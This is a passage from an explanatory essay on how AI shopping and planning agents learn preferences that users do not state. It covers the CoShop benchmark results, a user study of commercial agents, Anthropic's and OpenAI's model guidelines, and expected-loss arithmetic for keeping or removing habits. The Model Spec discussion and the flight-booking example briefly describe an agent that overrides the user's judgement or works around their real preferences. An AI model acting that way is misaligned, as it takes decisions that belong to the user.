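- For **experience features**, the person has to see examples.
- For **credence features**, such as the choice between two unfamiliar fabrics, the person needs an explanation.

An experience feature still belongs to the product. It differs from an experiential preference, which could be about the shopping itself.

To test the idea, the researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature, and people differed in which features they found hard. They stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. But the researchers counted any non-blank answer as a preference, so some people may have written something just because the form asked again. The poster study also suggested that a plausible answer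 may not describe what someone will be happy with.

### A shopping test that agents mostly fail

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated user choose clothes, films or books. Each simulated user is based on a real customer, and the target is the last item that the customer bought or rated highly. The test has four stages:

1. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns. It can search the catalogue, ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items.
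2. It searches the catalogue more thoroughly.
3. It writes a report recommending five items.
4. The user picks one of them, considering only the preferences they have formed by then.

The user and the agent succeed if the user picks the target item. The user starts with a few preferences and forms others only when the agent takes the right action. A question brings out a preference about a search feature, but the other two kinds of preference require an example or an explanation. An agent may therefore find the right item and still fail, because the user hasn't learned enough to recognize it.

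The researchers tested five language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 100 users for each type of product. None exceeded 56%.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The main problem was learning the user's preferences, not searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all of the preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to learn them by talking to the user. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when users could answer any question and 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations.

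In the conversations, the agents asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. Their descriptions of the examples often repeated what the user had already asked for, so the user learned nothing new. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the user had clearly said, and ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, typically used all five turns and did better overall.

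When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue, its average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. But a complete description of a film could cover nearly 90 features, and a person, unlike a simulated user, would soon stop reading.

The simulation's sorting of features is also questionable. The researchers sorted them automatically, using each customer's past purchases, and "waterproof" was labeled as something that clothes shoppers could judge only after seeing examples. Most people could say, if asked, whether they need a waterproof coat, so the benchmark probably makes questions look less useful than they are.

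CoShop also treats every feature of the target as something the customer wanted. Someone who bought a red sweater with a hood may have wanted the colour and put up with the hood. If the customer bought it on impulse and regretted it, an agent would still get full marks for finding it. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent helps people learn about their options, but not whether the agent can tell a preference from a bias.

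*AcCoRD* also makes its simulated shoppers more realistic by having some ask for a feature that no available product has, then settle for a different one when the agent can't find it. Others have preferences but would accept a less satisfying alternative. An agent that treated everything these shoppers said as a fixed requirement would serve them badly.

### Memory, questions and complaints

Saracay and colleagues tested whether an agent needs fewer questions when it remembers its user, by giving two of the models each customer's earlier ratings. With the ratings, both models did worse on all three types of product, although most of the differences were small enough to be chance. The largest was for GPT-4.1 mini, whose accuracy on films fell from 46% to 24%. Its users also formed fewer preferences during the conversation, perhaps because the model relied on the ratings and told them less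 about the films.

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, past choices were a slightly better guide than written instructions, but the new choices were of the same kind as the old ones. An assistant can learn little from someone's sandal purchases about which hiking boots they need.

Asking more questions won't necessarily help either. The agents in AM-Bench rarely asked for clarification, while those in CoShop typically asked six to ten questions and still failed. A question is useful when the user knows the answer and the agent doesn't. An agent wastes a turn if it asks whether comedy is essential after the user has already said so, or which tread depth the user wants when the user has never heard of tread depth.

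Real users have complained about how much agents communicate and how they do it. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who were new to agents try two commercial ones, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. In one-hour sessions, each person attempted two of three tasks that depend heavily on personal taste: planning a three-day holiday, making slides they would be willing to present, and finding the best way to spend $2,000 on their own development.

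The participants generally completed the tasks and were impressed. But they found that the agents produced an overwhelming amount to read, did not adapt to different ways of working, and required trust before they had shown they were reliable. The agents' abilities also didn't match what people expected, and the agents lacked the awareness of their own work needed for good collaboration.

These complaints are hard to fix at the same time. An agent that checks with its user more often may adapt better to them, but it also gives them more to read. Shome and colleagues did not compare delegation with doing the tasks unaided, so the study can't show whether people would rather have planned the holiday themselves.

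### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies can also tell a model how to treat preferences a user doesn't state. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the user's underlying goals and the unstated standards an answer should meet. It should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives while caring about their wellbeing, including in the long term.

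Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* accepts that people may rely on Claude if they would endorse doing so on reflection. Someone who needs a working program may be happy never to learn to code, but a student may want to learn. Giving them both a finished program would help the first person but deprive the student of a chance to learn that they valued. The online version warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect these ideals.

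OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind the revision, including faithfulness to human intent and strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves.

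These two values can conflict when a model suspects that a user wants something other than what they asked for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Model Spec's passage on this conflict. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases the user did not foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. Under the Model Spec, the model should therefore consider how the user might respond to more information or more thought, and raise the matter when appropriate. The example given is an angry email that the user might regret sending. The model may help the user reflect, but it must not treat its own prediction as the user's decision.

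That rule works well for the email, because nearly anyone can see why its writer might regret it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers this obvious and give little guidance on hard cases. The neon pencils are a harder case, because an agent has to suspect that something is missing before it can mention it. It also can't raise everything a user might miss, so it has to judge which omissions matter.

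Under the revision, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, a model should also use its memory of past conversations without generalizing too much from them or letting them override the details of a request. If the shopper says "only what is on the list", the agent should not add markers just because they were in her old carts. But the model still has to decide how many past purchases make a pattern.

Another change in the revision could weaken protection for preferences that users don't state. Users previously could not switch off the rule about controlling side effects, and now they can. A user who tells an agent to do whatever it takes may not know which side effects they are allowing. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he notes that it may make little practical difference.

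The two companies differ slightly in emphasis. Anthropic includes long-term wellbeing among the things Claude should care about, while the Model Spec passage stresses that the final decision belongs to the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company does not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society.

Both documents require the model to predict what someone would endorse on reflection, which can be difficult, as Alice's conflicting requests about fast food show. Models also do not reliably follow these documents. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

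### When keeping a bias costs less than losing a preference

An agent that can't tell whether a habit is a preference or a bias can still compare how bad each mistake would be. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Mindermann on the theorem about inferring rewards, argues in *The low cost of human preference incoherence* for keeping most quirks, because he is more afraid of losing a valid preference than of treating a bias as one.

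Armstrong also expects that keeping a bias will usually do little harm. He compares it to a government that imposes a price control on bread and never revises it. Bakers respond with smaller loaves and more cake, and everyone loses a little. Biases tend to be inconsistent in a similar way, so a capable AI could satisfy them narrowly and pursue the person's other aims by another route. He grants that some biases do more harm, such as the fear of flying and the excessive attention people give to terrorism. Even then, he thinks an AI could reassure people with a show of security while devoting most of its effort to greater dangers.

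A commenter on the essay raised a serious worry about the bread example, that an AI that can work around a bias can work around a real preference in the same way. The flight-booking agent satisfied the wish for a cheap ticket and worked around everything else. Another problem is that people might reject the show of security if they knew what it was for.

The part of the argument about unequal costs doesn't depend on clever workarounds, and a little arithmetic makes it precise. Let p be the probability that a habit reflects a real preference, L the loss from removing it if it does, and K the loss from keeping it if it is a bias. Removing the habit has the lower expected loss when

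(1 − p) × K > p × L, or equivalently p < K/(K + L)

In one invented case, an agent is deciding whether to leave out the extras that a shopper usually adds to her cart. In another, a man owes $3,000 on a credit card at 24% interest while keeping $3,000 in a savings account that pays 2%, which costs him about $660 a year. He may want the cash for emergencies, or he may never have compared the two rates. Suppose that if the agent paid off the card with his savings, he would notice and could get the cash back, after some worry that he would pay $100 to avoid.

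| | School-supply extras | Card debt and savings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a real preference (p) | 40% | 40% |
| Loss from removing a real preference (L) | $30 | $100 |
| Loss from keeping a bias for a year (K) | $12 | $660 |
| Expected loss from removing the habit | $12.00 | $40 |
| Expected loss from keeping the habit | $7.20 | $396 |
| Remove the habit if p is below | 29% | 87% |

The agent should leave the extras alone, even though they are more likely to be a bias than a preference. The probability is the same for the debt, but the agent should not leave it alone, because the error is expensive and repeats every month. Armstrong's rule therefore suits the shopper but not this man.

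Whether he should pay off the card depends on whether he can get the money back. If the card company lowered his limit and he then lost his job, having no savings might cost him $5,000. The expected loss from paying off the card would rise to $2,000, so keeping the savings would be better.

L is the hardest number to find. A wasted $12 appears on a receipt, but the loss of an evening of browsing isn't recorded anywhere. An agent that counts only the losses it can measure will set L too low and remove too much, much as an agent optimizing an incomplete proxy sacrifices whatever the proxy omits.

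The table also leaves out asking, which is the obvious thing to do before moving someone's savings. Suppose a question costs the shopper $1 worth of attention, and her answer correctly identifies what she values with probability r. If the agent follows her answer, its expected loss is

1 + (1 − r) × (12.00 + 7.20)

When r is 80%, this is $4.84, so asking is better than silently keeping the extras. When r is 60%, it is $8.68, and not asking is better. Questions are therefore more useful when people know their own preferences than when they have never had to notice them.

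### Trials the user can undo

When an agent can't trust a user's answer, it can run a *reversible trial*, in which it makes a change for a set period, keeps the old arrangement ready, and then asks which one the user wants. With the man's permission, for example, it could put $500 of his savings toward his debt for a two-month trial. If the smaller savings balance bothers him, he can have the cash back without explaining why.

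However, if he had never compared the rates, leaving the other $2,500 where it is for two months would cost him about $92. With a 60% chance that this is a bias, the expected cost of waiting is $55, which is more than the $40 expected loss from paying off the whole debt at once. The trial makes sense only when a mistake would be hard to undo. If losing his savings might cost him $5,000, the agent's best choice without a trial is to change nothing, which has an expected loss of $396, so it is reasonable to accept an expected cost of $55 to find out more.

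The same reasoning limits how much effort a test is worth. Even knowing the shopper's preference perfectly would save her only $7.20 a year on average, so she shouldn't spend an hour on an experiment. If the result would hold for the next five Augusts, it is worth up to $36.

A method that takes less effort is a *visible default*, in which the agent acts on its best guess and shows that guess where the user can easily change it. Next to the cheapest flight, it could write, "This ticket is nonrefundable and has an 11-hour layover. A refundable one with a two-hour layover costs $90 more." The traveller then learns about two qualities they hadn't mentioned. Telling users about a feature before they have a preference about it is also some of what the agents in CoShop failed to do.

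Each of these notes takes some attention, and Shome's participants were already overwhelmed. An agent should probably show only the few guesses that would do the most harm if wrong. Leaving a default unchanged also doesn't show that the user likes it. For frequent, low-stakes choices, the agent could vary the default and see whether the user keeps changing it back to the same setting. This would sometimes give the user a setting they dislike, so they should agree to the test first.

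Before an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email or buying a nonrefundable ticket, the agent should show the user what it is about to do and wait. The person in Wheeler's survey wanted this for appointments.

Undoing a purchase also can't give the shopper back her evening of looking through pens. For activities like this, the agent could start with the part she complains about, buying the glue sticks the first year and leaving her the markers. If she later asks it to buy the markers too, she has lost little by waiting, although a shopper who would gladly have given up the whole chore will have spent one more August on it.
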